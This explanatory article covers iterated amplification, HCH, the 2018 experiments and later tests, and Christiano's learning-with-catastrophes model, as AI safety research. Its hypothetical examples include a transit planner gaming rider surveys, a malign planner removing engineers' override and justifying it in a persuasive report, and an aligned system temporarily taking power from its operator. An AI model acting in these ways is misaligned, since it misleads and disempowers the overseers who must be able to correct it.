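# Iterated amplification and its relation to learning with catastrophes

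## Two problems in training AI beyond human level

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on work that no person can do or judge unaided. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI when the main paper on the method came out, developed it in a series of posts from 2016 on. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current AI model answer them, and a new model learns to give the combined answer directly. Christiano also proposed learning with catastrophes, a separate approach to training a system that must never make certain mistakes.

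The two proposals address different ways training can go wrong. In the first, the people training a system can't tell good work from bad, so they train it toward the wrong goal. In the second, they can tell the difference and the system nearly always does good work, but it does something disastrous in a rare or unfamiliar situation.

### How training works

Suppose a city wants an AI system to plan its public transit. The system receives maps, travel surveys and a budget, and returns routes, timetables and operating rules. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. In modern machine learning, developers train the policy instead of writing it by hand. They start with a model whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and a training program changes those numbers a little at a time until the behaviour scores well.

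In *supervised learning*, each input comes with the right answer, called a label, and training moves the model's answers towards the labels. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model acts and receives a number, the *reward*, instead of a right answer, and training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. Labels and rewards are both *training signals*. The inputs come from the *training distribution*, which is the range of situations used in training and how often each one occurs. For the transit planner, this might be the records of several hundred mid-sized cities in ordinary years.

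Both kinds of learning optimise an average. Write D for the training distribution, x for an input drawn from it, π for the policy and r for the reward. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward:

E over x ~ D of r(x, π(x))

The reward r may not measure what the city wants. The average reward also gives little weight to inputs that are rare in D and none to inputs outside it.

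### Where the training signal comes from

Machine-learning theory mostly studies how to learn from a given training signal. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short public account of the method, starts from the fact that someone has to produce that signal. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes three sources of this signal.

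An algorithm can sometimes supply the training signal, for example by counting the score in a game of Go or checking whether a list of numbers is in order. When no program can do this, a person often can, by performing the task or judging the result. People label images for supervised learning, and they can compare an agent's attempts for reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot movement without access to the reward function. People gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to train some complex new behaviours.

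Some tasks lie beyond both. Nobody can look at a proposed transit system for a large city and say reliably how good it is, or draw up an excellent one to serve as the label. The paper's examples, by source of signal and kind of learning, are these:

| | Algorithm | Human | "Beyond human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
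| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues knew of no general method for the tasks in the right-hand column. People may be able to judge such work in the very long run, for example by watching economic growth over several years, but feedback that slow is of little use for training. Christiano had made the same point about urban planning in February 2017. Developers could train a system to produce plans that sound good to people, but to get plans better than people can recognise, they would seemingly have to spend billions of dollars building what the system proposed and reporting what worked.

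### When the objective is wrong

Developers who cannot measure what they want usually measure a *proxy*, something that tends to correlate with it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which may track long-term benefit to society reasonably well. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise reported satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

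Suppose the city rewards its planner according to how satisfied riders say they are three months after a change. The survey looked like a sensible choice because, among the plans that human planners would draw up, the better ones mostly do get better ratings. A strong optimiser searches a far wider set of plans, and the highest-rated plans in that set need not be the best ones. Some put off track maintenance until after the survey, and others concentrate new service in districts whose residents answer surveys. The planner is working as trained and earns a high reward on average across all its training cities, so further training can make its plans worse.

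Christiano argued in 2017 that a reward function that only approximates what people want is likely to fail once the agent becomes sophisticated enough, unless the reward function becomes more sophisticated too. Iterated amplification attempts this by making the overseer (whoever supplies the training signal) more capable as the agent improves.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, had already sorted machine learning accidents by cause. It attributed harmful side effects and "reward hacking" to a wrong objective function, and treated an objective that is impractical to evaluate as a separate cause. Either problem could affect the transit planner. Rider surveys are easy to collect but would give it the wrong objective. Thirty years of results would provide the right objective, or nearly so, but no city can wait for them before each training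 step.

### When the average is good and one case is a disaster

Suppose the city solves all of this by assembling a panel of experts who, with AI assistance, can score any plan accurately. The planner trains on those scores and does very well. Then a flood closes a tunnel on the same day as a power fault, a combination that appears nowhere in its training data, and the planner's operating rules send trains into the tunnel.

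Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event bad enough that even one occurrence is unacceptable, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. A model can behave this way even if the reward was correct and its average reward in training was high. Its behaviour can be arbitrarily bad on inputs outside the training distribution, where training had no chance to correct it, or on a small part of that distribution, which hardly affects the average.

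A high average reward can hide rare catastrophes. Suppose a planner earns the full reward of 1 on 9,999 of every 10,000 decisions and 0 on the remaining one, where people die. Its average reward is 0.9999, so a developer who looks only at the average sees an almost perfect system. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in the next 10,000 decisions is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

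*Worst-case performance* is the system's behaviour on the worst input it could meet. No amount of sampling from D can guarantee good worst-case performance, because the sample may miss the worst input. In February 2018 Christiano called the difficulty of optimising worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI systems built with roughly today's methods might be impossible. He was mainly worried about powerful systems, whose failures could do irreversible damage before anyone had time to react.

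Progress on one problem may not help with the other. A better panel of judges doesn't help with the flooded tunnel if the panel never sees such a case, and a planner that handles every emergency flawlessly may still produce plans that game the rider survey. Daniel Ziegler, a researcher who has worked on training for high reliability, similarly divided alignment into overseeing work that is hard to judge and minimizing catastrophes in an episode of the AXRP podcast, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). He credited the division to Christiano.

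### Aligned, corrigible, malign

In April 2018, Christiano defined an AI system as *aligned* with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. In his early posts, he mostly used "benign" for roughly this property. The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If the planner shortens journeys because it mistakenly believes the city wants that, when the city actually wants lower fares, the planner is still aligned. An aligned system could also build an unaligned successor by accident.

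Christiano conceded that his definition of alignment is imprecise, and that nobody knows quite how to apply "trying" to a machine-learning system. It seems to be an error to infer the system's motives from the objective that shaped it. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans aim at it. Wei Dai, who has argued with Christiano about these ideas over several years, objected that the narrow definition treats some problems he considers urgent as matters of mere competence rather than alignment. These include helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. Christiano replied that he should not have used a definition to rank problems by urgency, but he kept the distinction so that he could discuss the problems separately.

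A *corrigible* system is disposed to keep its overseers informed and able to correct it. In June 2017, Christiano used the word very broadly to describe an agent that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, avoid unpleasant surprises and stay in effective control of their resources, and that ensures later AI systems continue to do the same. Others use narrower definitions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), for example, counts a goal as corrigible if it creates no incentive to avoid proper goal updates or shutdown. A planner that accepts every shutdown and correction but volunteers nothing about the weak points of its plans could meet this standard, but it would fall well short of Christiano's.

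A system can also be aligned without being corrigible. Christiano described one that pursues its operator's long-term values so single-mindedly that it temporarily takes power away from the operator, to expand faster or protect itself better. His own proposals aim at corrigibility, partly because he expects it to survive small errors. A corrigible system with a slightly wrong picture of what people want will still help them improve that picture.

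The last distinction is between failures of incompetence and malign failures. In a failure of incompetence, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs badly, like the planner that sends trains into a flooded tunnel because it has never seen a flood. Christiano calls these failures "benign", even though they can kill people and he thinks they could even threaten humanity's survival in high-stakes settings. In a *malign failure*, the system continues to act competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. A malign planner might use the flood as a pretext for routing all signal control through itself, and write a convincing report explaining why the engineers' override had to be removed.

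By 2018 Christiano aimed to rule out only malign failures in the worst case, because he thought eliminating incompetence from every possible situation was neither necessary nor possible. This goal is narrower than the 2016 definition of a catastrophe suggests, since the speeding car may be merely incompetent. He also admitted that the line between malign and incompetent failures blurs. If a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction, a small error in the prediction makes a powerful search work against what the person really wants. This is another case of Goodhart's law, in which a mistake of competence has the same effect as a hostile motive. Christiano hoped that aiming for corrigible rather than optimal behaviour would keep the two kinds of failure more distinct, but he called this hope "highly speculative".

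### The research programme

In February 2017 Christiano set out three directions for research:

- **Reliability and robustness.** The aim is a system that does not behave terribly on unfamiliar inputs or with small probability. He thought researchers understood and recognised this problem fairly well, and that it looked really hard.
- **Oversight and reward learning.** The aim is a training objective close enough to what people want, most likely one learned from human judgments. He considered the available approaches here much closer to working than those for robustness.
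- **Deliberation and amplification.** The aim is to get good judgments on questions where unaided human judgment gives out. He could not say how hard this was, and he found almost nobody working on it.

Reward learning and amplification bear on the problem of the wrong objective. Robustness bears on the rare disaster.

Christiano also listed three requirements for a solution. A *secure* method works even in an adversarial environment, so that no input causes the system to turn actively against its users. A *competitive* method yields systems about as capable and efficient as any that developers could build without it. More precisely, the share of resources devoted to alignment should shrink towards zero as AI systems grow more powerful. Otherwise the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the most risk. A *scalable* method keeps working as the underlying learning algorithms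 improve, which probably rules out hand-written reward functions.

These demands are so strict that researchers could spend years seeking a method they know to be robust without finding one or proving that none exists, while the systems people actually build turn out to be reliable enough. Christiano defended the demands on the grounds that nobody can say in advance what is impossible. If there is a fundamental obstacle, he wanted to understand it in detail so that people could prepare for a future without a fully satisfying solution.

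His posts from this period often speak of "AI control", after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage, where he would later say "alignment". He changed terms in 2017. The older phrase also covered ways of coping with an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's, such as locking it in a secure environment. The main texts appeared in this order:

- **May 2016:** *Learning with catastrophes*.
- **October 2016:** posts on *reliability amplification*, which is meant to lower the probability that an AI system fails, and *security amplification*, which addresses the rare inputs that make it fail.
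- **February 2017:** the three directions and three requirements.
- **March 2017:** a plan for combining reward learning, robustness and amplification into "benign" model-free RL (reinforcement learning in which the agent does not plan with an explicit model of its environment).
- **February 2018:** a survey of techniques for improving worst-case performance.
- **October 2018:** the paper by Christiano and colleagues, with the first experiments.

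Many of the copies people now read are dated later than the original posts because Christiano (2018) began republishing them as a single sequence, *Iterated Amplification*, on 29 October 2018.

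## How iterated amplification trains a system

In iterated amplification, a person works through a hard question with help from copies of an AI model, and the model then trains on the person's conclusions. For example, a planner who cannot judge two transit designs unaided could make some progress by asking the copies what each design would cost, which riders it would serve badly and what could go wrong with it, and then weighing the answers. A copy can split these questions further. To estimate construction costs, it can find comparable projects and work out how this one differs.

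When OpenAI described the method in 2018, it assumed that the person can identify the smaller parts of a given piece of a task and can do very small instances of the task unaided. For example, someone defending a computer network could separately consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. After enough splitting, all that remains is to judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Researchers disagree about how many real tasks can be split this way.

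### Amplification and distillation

Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the composite system in which a person H works on a problem with the help of several copies of a model X. In the version they built, every task is a question. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion, which a copy of X answers. H reads the answer before writing the next subquestion, so later subquestions can depend on earlier answers. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H answers Q.

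This process, called amplification, is slow because a single answer takes several calls to the model X and some of H's time. Distillation avoids this delay by training X on pairs of questions and amplified answers until it can give such answers in one step, without H or subquestions. The improved X then becomes the assistant, so H can handle harder questions than before.

The 2018 experiments used supervised learning for distillation, training X with the amplified system's answers as labels. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications, distillation would instead mean learning a reward function from the amplified system and training X to maximise it. For the transit planner, H and the assistants would then grade plans rather than write them.

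The method works only if Amplify^H(X) does better than X alone, though the margin can be small. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, their answer is still a useful label. Christiano and colleagues argued that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than a team of people, because the collaboration doesn't have to be efficient or run in parallel, and copies trained only to solve the problem in front of them would have no office politics. That last advantage assumes that the trained copies have no aims of their own, which critics dispute.

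At the start X answers at random, so Amplify^H(X) amounts to H working alone. H can answer some easy questions, and X learns to copy those answers. With X's help on easy questions, H can answer slightly harder ones, and X learns those too. X therefore always trains towards answers a little better than its own. As X improves, the amplified system does too, because it contains X.

### Four processes in parallel

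Training a neural network takes far more labels than a person could write, even with fast assistants. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model, H', to predict what H does. Their algorithm runs four processes at the same time:

1. A program draws a question Q from a distribution D, and H answers it with X's help. The program stores the whole transcript, (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₙ, Aₙ, A), where each Qᵢ is a subquestion, each Aᵢ is X's reply and A is H's final answer.
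2. H' trains on these transcripts to predict H's decisions, which are the subquestions and the final answer.
3. The program draws many more questions from D, and Amplify^H'(X) answers them without the person. This yields a large supply of pairs (Q, A).
4. X trains on those pairs by supervised learning.

H' only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take much less data than learning to solve the whole task. But H has to keep supplying new transcripts during training because X's replies change. Early on, X returns nonsense, and later it returns sensible replies to hard subquestions, so H' keeps receiving replies unlike those in its older transcripts.

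All four processes run at the same time, so training isn't divided into separate rounds, though "round" is a convenient word for one cycle of amplification and distillation. The training target keeps changing, which could make training unstable, so Christiano and colleagues generated the amplified answers with a running average of X over about 1,000 training batches instead of the latest version.

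The distribution D has to include both the questions people want answered and every subquestion that comes up in answering them, because X learns to answer only what it trains on. In a realistic application, the designers might start with a list of questions and would then have to build a suitable D around it.

Many questions also concern material too large for H to read, such as a hundred-page design document. X processes all of it, while H looks at small parts as needed. Ideally, H can break up a question such as "what are the largest risks in this design?" without having read the whole document, and keep going until each subquestion depends on an isolated fact. In the experiments, H got these facts by asking *primitive questions*, whose correct answers came immediately from the material itself rather than from X.

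### A worked example

One of the five experimental tasks is about permutations. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items going to the same place. Take the numbers 1 to 8 and this cycle:

1 → 4 → 2 → 7 → 5 → 3 → 8 → 6 → 1

So σ(1) = 4 and σ(4) = 2. The notation σ^k(x) means the result of applying σ k times, starting from x. The question is what σ^13(1) equals.

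H knows how to halve the exponent. For an even number of steps, σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)). For an odd number, H does the same and then applies σ once more. To find σ^13(1), H asks X for σ^6(1) and gets 8. H then asks for σ^6(8) and gets 5. Finally, H looks up σ(5), a primitive question, and answers 3.

This works only if X can already compute sixth powers. The table shows how X learns to do this, assuming that each distillation succeeds completely.

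| Round | Powers X can answer beforehand | Powers H can now answer with X | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2 to 3 | σ^3(1) = 7, σ^3(7) = 8, σ^3(8) = 4, σ^3(4) = 5 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | 4 to 7 | σ^6(1) = 8, σ^6(8) = 5 |
| 3 | 2 to 7 | 8 to 15 | σ^13(1) = 3 |
| 4 | 2 to 15 | 16 to 31 | σ^26(1) = 2 |
| 5 | 2 to 31 | 32 to 63 | σ^52(1) = 5 |

In round 1, H needs no help from X, because two or three look-ups are enough. In round 2, H gets σ^6(1) by asking X for σ^3(1), which is 7, and then σ^3(7), which is 8. After round 3, X can answer σ^13(1) directly.

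Without distillation, the work grows quickly. To find σ^52(1), H would have to work through 31 questions: the original, two about σ^26, four about σ^13, eight about σ^6 and sixteen about σ^3. With a trained X, H handles only the original question and X answers the two about σ^26.

The example also shows why D matters. If every training question asked for a thirteenth power, X would never learn sixth powers, and H would get useless replies. Christiano and colleagues picked one of the five ranges in the table with equal probability, then picked an exponent within it, so every question's subquestions came up often in training.

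X need not learn the halving method, because the decomposition only generates the training data. X receives the whole permutation as input, whereas H looks up one value at a time. In the cycle above, eight steps lead back to the start, so thirteen steps end at the same place as five, and X could learn to exploit that. Christiano and colleagues considered this freedom important because dividing an interesting problem into independent pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole.

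Distillation is imperfect in practice. When Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy on this task by depth of recursion, X was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. At each depth, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than X was one level down, because it needed several correct replies from X to answer one question correctly.

### The limit: humans consulting HCH

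According to Christiano and colleagues, if all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. In January 2016, Christiano had described the ideal version of this team and named it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a machine that answers each question exactly as that person would if they had access to the machine. So the person consults a copy who can consult further copies, and so on without end.

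If each person asks ten subquestions and the consultation goes six levels deep, the tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 people. Nobody could assemble a team that large, and training never uses one. Each successful round adds one level to the tree that X imitates, while the computation X needs to produce an answer stays the same.

Christiano offered HCH as his best precise definition of what a person would conclude after ideal reflection, though he acknowledged many problems with it. An actual learning algorithm can only approximate HCH. The algorithm predicts what the person would say after consulting the algorithm's earlier predictions. This is easier to implement than predicting HCH directly, but probably less accurate. In 2016, Christiano doubted that such a system would be as capable as the learning algorithm allows. He thought a version based on reinforcement learning,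 in which the person evaluates answers with the system's help, could probably reach that level.

In symbols, HCH = Amplify^H(HCH), so HCH is a *fixed point* of amplification, meaning that amplifying it gives back the same system. Commenting on the 2018 republication of Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, a reader called cousin_it objected that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. For example, if the person passes every question on unchanged and repeats whatever comes back, any answer satisfies the equation.

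The permutation task avoids this difficulty. Each question leads to questions about smaller powers and eventually to look-ups, so after enough rounds the correct answers no longer depend on how X behaved at the start. There is no such guarantee when a person thinks through an open-ended question, because the subquestions might lead back to the original one.

### Comparison with AlphaZero, debate and recursive reward modelling

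The training loop closely resembles those of expert iteration, a method that Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber published in 2017, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. In AlphaZero, a neural network suggests moves, and a search program uses those suggestions to look ahead and find better ones. The network is then trained to pick the moves that the search found, so the next search starts with better suggestions. The search corresponds to amplification, and training the network on its results corresponds to distillation.

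Christiano and colleagues describe both methods as related to dynamic programming, in which a program solves small cases, stores the results in a table and uses them to solve larger cases. A neural network replaces the table when there are too many cases to list.

The crucial difference between AlphaZero and iterated amplification is the source of the objective. The rules of Go determine who won, and AlphaZero searches for moves that lead to wins. Iterated amplification has no such external standard, and what counts as a good answer is implicit in how H splits questions and combines the replies. When H compares transit designs, combining the replies involves value judgments, such as how much disruption during construction the city should accept for better service later. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would learn these judgments while it learned to do the work.

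Because there is no external standard, the loop also has no way to expose a mistake in the decomposition. Suppose H forgets the extra step for odd powers. H will then treat σ^3 as two steps, which makes σ^6 four steps and σ^13 eight. X will learn that σ^13(1) is 1 and will score perfectly on the measure used in training. A comparable error in AlphaZero's search would make the program lose games, which would expose the problem.

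Two related proposals, debate and recursive reward modelling, also use AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. In debate, the debaters answer the subquestions, and training rewards them for defending a particular answer to the main question. Amplification instead gives each subquestion to an independent copy of X. In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, assistants help a person evaluate an agent's work, and the agent trains on that evaluation as a reward, whereas X in the 2018 amplification experiments learned to reproduce the amplified system's answers.

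### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on five small computational tasks. In each, X received a large amount of data, such as a permutation or a graph (a set of points and the connections between them), and answered questions about it. A hard-coded program played the role of H.

| Task | Question | How H decomposes it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | What is σ^k(x)? | Halve the exponent | 7,000 |
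| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | Look up the definition, then evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all strings that match a pattern? | Set the first wildcard to 0, then to 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected vertices containing x? | Find a vertex on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that vertex's label | 20,000 |
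| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first vertex on the path, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

The shortest-path task needs a more elaborate decomposition than the table can show. To find the first vertex on the path from x to y, H first asks X the same question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x. It checks that both candidates are neighbours of x and keeps the one closer to y. This decomposition asks the original question again, which is the situation that worried cousin_it, but a random neighbour can replace a bad answer. When the answers to its subquestions are inconsistent, H returns a special symbol instead of guessing.

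For comparison, the team trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning on the correct answers. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks without seeing those answers, and at worst needed modestly more training steps than supervised learning. The goal was to match supervised learning, because amplification is meant for cases where no correct labels exist.

Supervised learning took tens of millions of labelled examples, more than an expert could realistically write, while iterated amplification took 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H. It needed fewer because H was asked only for decompositions, which are much simpler than the behaviour X eventually learns. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more calls, because H' might have to be a good language model before it could imitate a person.

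Amplification also used about twice as much computation per question. Each amplified answer took between 3 and 10 calls to X and to H', and X trained on each resulting pair about ten times, so generating the data took roughly as much computation as training on it. The team kept the elapsed time the same by generating data on a second machine in parallel.

The tasks grew harder during training, increasing from 8 elements to 64 in steps, each taken when X correctly predicted at least 85% of the amplified answers. Supervised learning also needed this gradual increase to learn the tasks in reasonable time.

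The main simplification in the experiments was that no human decomposed the tasks. OpenAI wrote that using a real person would have introduced complications, and that it planned to use one later. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments therefore did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model can learn the messy decompositions people would produce. They also chose tasks with known correct answers so that they could measure success easily, trained X only by supervised learning, and had a ready-made distribution of questions. The results do show that the loop can be stable and efficient even though X's training targets keep changing and it never sees a correct label.

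### Tests since 2018

Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, still counted iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. In the paper's experiments, people checked facts with an AI assistant's help, which resembles a single step of amplification. The AI alone judged 87.7% of sentences correctly. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people judged the cases in which the AI had low confidence, using the evidence it had found. When they also saw the AI's verdict, they relied on it too much. The researchers did not train a new model on the combined judgments, so the experiments did not test the loop.

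Deep Cogito uses the name more loosely. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced language models "trained using Iterated Distillation and Amplification". The company amplifies a model by giving it more computation, for example to reason at length, check its answers or sample several responses, and then trains the model to produce the improved result directly. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) compared this with AlphaGo's cycle of search and retraining, and reported a model whose chains of reasoning were 60% shorter than those of a DeepSeek model that it matched or beat. This method follows the same general loop at large scale, but no person splits questions or combines answers, so it provides little evidence about whether amplification can pass on a person's judgment.

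*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to delegate subtasks to copies of itself. The model decides when to delegate, writes the instructions and combines the results. It learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for solving its own task and, in some experiments, a bonus that depends on how many of its subtasks succeed. After training on crafting puzzles of medium difficulty, the model could solve much harder ones by delegating further. The rewards came from programs that checked the result or from another AI model acting as judge, so the training relied on an external objective, which iterated amplification is designed to do without. The trained model also keeps delegating when people use it, whereas distillation would teach it to answer directly.

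Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, moved part of the judging into the model. Before delegating a subtask, the model writes criteria for success, and it later scores the result against them. Lyu and colleagues trained these criteria against verified outcomes instead of the model's overall task reward. They reasoned that a model which both writes the criteria and does the work could drift towards high scores without really improving. Iterated amplification has no verified outcomes to train against when a task is beyond human judgment.

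A small model in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) also learned to call copies of itself, but by imitating examples from a much larger model. This training used distillation without amplifying the small model's own abilities.

In November 2026, Shin, Chen and colleagues published *Compositional Self-Improvement*, the closest thing to a new test of the full loop. They cite the 2018 paper as a precedent. Their model answers the parts of a problem, and either a fixed rule or the model itself combines the answers into a label for the whole. The model then trains on these labels and repeats the process with harder problems. As a control, they had the model label the harder problems directly. They proved that the combined labels are more accurate than the direct labels whenever the error rate of the parts plus the error rate of the combining rule is lower than the model's error rate on the whole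 problem.

The first experiments used small models on three artificial tasks. In one task, a model that could navigate a single room learned over twelve rounds to plan routes through up to thirteen connected rooms. The same schedule with direct labels brought little or no improvement. The result depended heavily on the model's initial accuracy. A model that solved 99.4% of single rooms at the start finished with an average accuracy of 80.9% on the larger layouts, while one that started at 79.9% finished at 19.4%.

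Two further problems arose even when the parts were correct. In the addition task, the model added blocks of digits separately and joined the sums, which gives a wrong label when a carry crosses from one block to the next. Training on these wrong labels eventually made the model worse, and removing them let it improve again. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The rule compared the longest runs in the two halves, so no label described a longer run that crossed the middle. Removing the wrong labels did not help here. When the crossing run was three symbols longer than any run in either half, the model's accuracy was close to zero.

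Shin and colleagues then moved to language models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. One model could already handle 119 individual computer commands and trained in three rounds on sequences of two, three and four commands. It averaged 88% accuracy on sequences of two to six commands when the individual commands had appeared in the training sequences. Accuracy fell to 46% on sequences made up entirely of commands that it could handle individually but that had never appeared in a training sequence. Models of every size also improved at answering questions such as "In what year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?" For the smallest model, only 45% of the first round's combined labels were correct, compared with 65% for the largest.

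These experiments go well beyond the toy problems of 2018, because the models work with ordinary language and train on their own combined answers. They still leave out the person, since the researchers or the dataset supplied every decomposition. Every task also had correct answers to measure the result against.

The project *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks* aims to have a model learn the decomposition as well. The model would be trained by reinforcement learning to split hard tasks into subtasks that a weaker model can carry out and that a person or a human-level model can judge. The reward would depend on whether the final answer is correct, so the training would again need tasks with a known outcome. The plan comes from a position paper, *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025). It relies on the hypothesis that the complete solution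 will be aligned if the solutions to the subtasks are. Mai and colleagues want researchers to measure whether this holds.

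## The model of learning with catastrophes

Iterated amplification improves the answers a model learns from, but the model can still behave disastrously on questions missing from its training sample. Christiano described this danger formally in May 2016, two years before the amplification experiments. Machine learning can usually rule out catastrophic behaviour only under strong statistical assumptions, such as that the situations a system meets in use resemble those in training. *Learning with catastrophes* describes a model in which a system can avoid catastrophes under much weaker assumptions. Christiano left the design of a practical algorithm as an open problem.

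### Episodes, transcripts and the oracle

In the model, an agent A interacts with its environment in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a *transcript* τ, which records everything A observed and did, and a reward r between 0 and 1. For example, if A dispatches a city's trains, an episode might be one day of service. The transcript would hold the day's sensor readings and A's signals to the trains, and the reward might be the share of passengers who arrived on time. Supervised learning is the special case where each transcript contains a single input and its label.

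During training, a judge called the *catastrophe oracle* can read any transcript and decide whether it is catastrophic. Christiano's example is a quality-assurance analyst, though a very capable system would need a more capable judge. The oracle can assess invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before A has acted in the world.

Once A is deployed, it cannot consult the oracle, because a train nearing a tunnel can't wait for an analyst to review the signal. If a real episode ever produces a catastrophic transcript, the algorithm fails immediately, whatever rewards it earned before. Christiano measures an algorithm by the probability that it causes a catastrophe and, separately, by the total reward it collects if it doesn't. Better punctuality therefore can't offset a flooded train, as it could if catastrophes were averaged into the reward.

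The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only when both of these conditions hold:

1. A chose to do something disastrous.
2. What A observed could plausibly happen, so people can fairly expect A to cope with it.

A dispatcher that sends a train into a tunnel despite a flood warning meets both conditions. If the water arrives without warning, the dispatcher has not made a bad decision. If the sensors report a city that could not physically exist, the observations are not plausible. The plausibility condition matters because training will use invented observations, and the dispatcher does not need to handle impossible ones. But an analyst might make the serious mistake of dismissing a flood and a power fault on the same day as implausible, which would leave the dispatcher unprotected against that combination.

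Reinforcement learning usually aims for as much reward as the best policy in some class C, such as all the policies that a neural network of a given size can represent. Christiano weakened this benchmark slightly, so that the agent only has to do as well as the best policy in C that never makes a catastrophic decision. If the highest-scoring dispatcher earns 0.95 by running trains until the water reaches the rails, and the best dispatcher that never takes such a risk earns 0.93, the agent only has to match 0.93. This benchmark is meaningful only if C contains at least one policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

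This is the online version, in which every real episode counts from the start. Christiano also described a batch version, in which the learner first receives a large number of training episodes and is judged only on its reward and its probability of catastrophe at test time. The batch version suits a dispatcher that can practise in a simulator, where a crash does no harm.

Christiano's later *Low stakes alignment* considers the opposite case, where the stakes of any single action are always small. Developers can then focus on average performance and keep retraining the system on new data. When conditions change, the system may do badly until it adapts, but the total loss is small because each decision matters little. This argument resembles the guarantees of online learning theory, although researchers usually can't prove such guarantees for neural networks. It fails when a single decision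 can be catastrophic, because the system has no chance to adapt afterwards.

### Searching every environment

If the oracle could answer an unlimited number of queries, learning with catastrophes would be straightforward. Christiano takes any online learning algorithm, meaning one that keeps learning as it acts, and "hardens" it with the following procedure before each episode:

1. Run A in every possible environment and collect the transcripts.
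2. If the oracle judges any of them catastrophic, train A on that transcript with a reward of −1 and repeat the search.

The real episode starts only when the search finds no catastrophic transcript. If A always responds in the same way to the same observations, no environment can then make it produce one. An agent that acts partly at random could pass the search and still fail later.

The procedure ends if A is a competent learner, meaning that it makes a limited number of mistakes before it performs as well as the best catastrophe-free policy. Every catastrophic transcript is such a mistake, because the catastrophe-free policy would have avoided the −1. Each pass through step 2 therefore uses up some of A's remaining mistakes. Christiano put the maximum number of passes at the time A needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. The episodes are presumably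 included because A also learns from real experience, which can change its behaviour and bring back an error.

The argument doesn't use the training distribution. The search covers every environment equally, so it doesn't matter how often, if ever, a flood has coincided with a power fault. But covering every environment makes the search large. If an episode has 20 steps and the environment can send one of two signals at each step, there are 2^20 possible sequences of observations, and each further step doubles the number.

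Random testing is an easier alternative, but a toy case shows why it falls short. Suppose that 20 yes/no features, such as whether the tunnel is flooded and whether backup power is on, describe everything the dispatcher needs to know. The dispatcher correctly handles all but one of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations, and people die in the one it gets wrong.

A developer who runs 1,000 tests on random combinations finds the fatal one with a probability of about 1,000 / 1,048,576, or 0.1%. Then the dispatcher goes to work and meets a million random combinations. The probability that it meets the fatal one at least once is

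1 − (1 − 1/1,048,576)^1,000,000 ≈ 61%

The tests and the real situations come from the same distribution, so unfamiliar inputs are not the cause of the failure. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), which reports an experiment in finding such failures, also notes that failures can go undetected even when the input distribution stays the same, if they are improbable enough. The developer would need about 3.1 million random tests for a 95% chance of finding the fatal combination. That is roughly three times the number of combinations, because random tests repeat some of them.

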